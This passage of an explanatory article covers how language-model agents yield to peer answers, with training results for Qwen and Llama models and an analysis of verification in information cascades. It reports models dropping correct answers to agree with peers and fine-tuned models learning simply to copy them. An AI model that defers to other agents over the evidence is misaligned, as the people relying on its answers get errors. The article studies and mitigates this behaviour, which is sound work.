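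Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers against a tempting alternative when its peers had always disagreed with it before, but only 54.0% when they had always agreed. Past agreement also made the model more likely to accept right answers. However, the peers gained this influence by matching the model's earlier answers, not by being right, so copies of the same model would gain it easily.

The prompts did moderately well. Averaged over the models, accuracy among peers was 52.4% when the prompt gave the model an independent persona and 48.2% when it asked the model to reflect. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, did worse, at 44.2%. It raised the rate at which models accepted corrections by 6.6 points but lowered their resistance by 16.3 points.

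The fine-tuned models may have learned to copy their peers. Qwen2.5-7B kept all its right answers when peers repeated them, and Llama 3.2 3B adopted 94.5% of the right answers that peers offered. An agent that always repeated its peers would score 100% on both measures, but it would fail when peers gave tempting wrong answers. Fine-tuning sometimes made models worse at resisting those answers.

Reinforcement learning worked better. The most successful version let the model reason freely and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. The model's accuracy was then 65.6% alone and 60.7% among peers. Reinforcement learning generally left resistance about where it had been before training and kept the improvement in accepting corrections. Some of that improvement came from better problem-solving, since Qwen2.5-14B corrected slightly more of its wrong answers when the peers offered only another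 wrong one.

It is unclear whether this training makes a model less sensitive to its peers. The abstract of the 2025 preprint reports that the best-performing method reduced models' robustness, while the results section describes their robustness as comparable to what it was before training. A summary of the conference version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, reports that robustness rose by about 4% in larger models trained with peers present and fell in models trained without them. Anyone training an agent this way should vary how often its peers are right, because an agent whose peers are usually wrong may learn to ignore everyone.

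### Checking instead of holding out

An agent that runs a test, looks up a source or solves the problem again from scratch gets a new signal, which it can use to judge whether the majority is right in this case. Xu and colleagues' less agreeable last speaker had no such signal, and an agent that only gives its own evidence more weight doesn't have one either.

In the opening example, the agent and the others disagree on 30 cases, and the others are right in 20 of them. If the panel settles these cases with a check that is right 90% of the time, it gets 27 of them right, which brings its total to 87 of 100. Even a check that is right 70% of the time gets 21, one more than always following the others. Disputed cases are often harder than average, so the builder should measure the check's accuracy on those cases alone.

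A fresh solution by the same model is the weakest check, because it tends to repeat the model's mistakes. It should at least come from a new prompt without the peers' answers or the agent's earlier reasoning. A tool result or a passage in a source depends less on the model itself. Hussain and Nielbo expect such checks to improve both resistance and receptivity where reasoning alone does not, but they have not tested this. Qu and colleagues also recommend checking each answer against the evidence. They cite earlier work in which models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback but corrected it more reliably with tools.

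### When an agent has reason to check

A check takes time and money, and an agent in a cascade may see little reason to run one. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2026) extends the 1992 model by letting each agent pay for a test after seeing the public history and its own signal. The test can prove one of the two answers true but can never prove the other. Everyone sees whether the agent ran the test and what the result was.

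Suppose an agent on the contract panel can search an archive for a document that proves a breach. If there was a breach, the search finds proof half the time, and if there was none, it finds nothing. Once two matching votes have started a cascade, a search would raise the chance that the agent's own vote is right by the amount shown in the table.

| Cascade | Agent's own letters | Agent's belief in a breach | Gain from searching |
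|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | Breach | 30% | 15 points |
| No breach | No breach | 7% | 3.6 points |
| Breach | No breach | 70% | 0 |
| Breach | Breach | 93% | 0 |

In the first two rows, the gain is the agent's belief in a breach multiplied by the 50% chance of finding proof. In the third row, an unsuccessful search would lower the agent's belief only from 70% to 54%, so it would vote for a breach whatever the search found. A test that can prove a breach but not rule one out therefore gives agents no reason to question a cascade that has wrongly settled on a breach.

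Suppose an agent searches only when it expects the search to improve its accuracy by more than 5 points. In the cascade on no breach, only an agent whose letters point to a breach will search, so searching shows everyone what its letters suggest. An unsuccessful search can therefore leave the public belief in a breach higher than it was before. That belief starts at 15.5%, rises to 30% when the agent decides to search, and falls only to 17.6% when the search finds nothing.

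Agents also learn from a decision not to search. If the next two agents both have letters that point to no breach, neither searches, and the public belief falls to about 3%. After that, even an agent whose letters point to a breach would gain only 3.6 points from a search, so nobody searches again. If there was a breach, there is a 9% chance that both agents' letters point to no breach, and the panel then stays wrong even though the proof may be in the archive. Cheredina and Lukyanov prove that when every test has a cost, even an endless sequence of agents runs only a finite number of tests, so the group may stop before it finds the proof.

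Agents check too little because each weighs the effort of checking only against the gain in its own accuracy. Proof found by agent 6 would also correct the votes of agents 7 to 11, but agent 6 doesn't count that benefit. Rewarding agents for finding proof can help, though some of the extra searches will change nothing. For example, if finding proof earns a reward worth 12 points of accuracy, an agent that is already 93% sure of a breach will search for the reward, while one that is 70% sure still won't.

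Language-model agents don't pay for their own tool calls, but an instruction to save tokens or to search only when necessary creates a similar choice. The builder can take that choice away from the agents by having a program require a check, for example whenever an agent's blind answer differs from the majority. That rule works only if the agents first answer without seeing each other's answers, because a cascade hides the disagreement that would trigger a check.

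Checking only disagreements also misses cases where all the agents make the same mistake, as they do in 10 of the 100 cases in the opening example. The program can estimate how common these cases are by also checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts.
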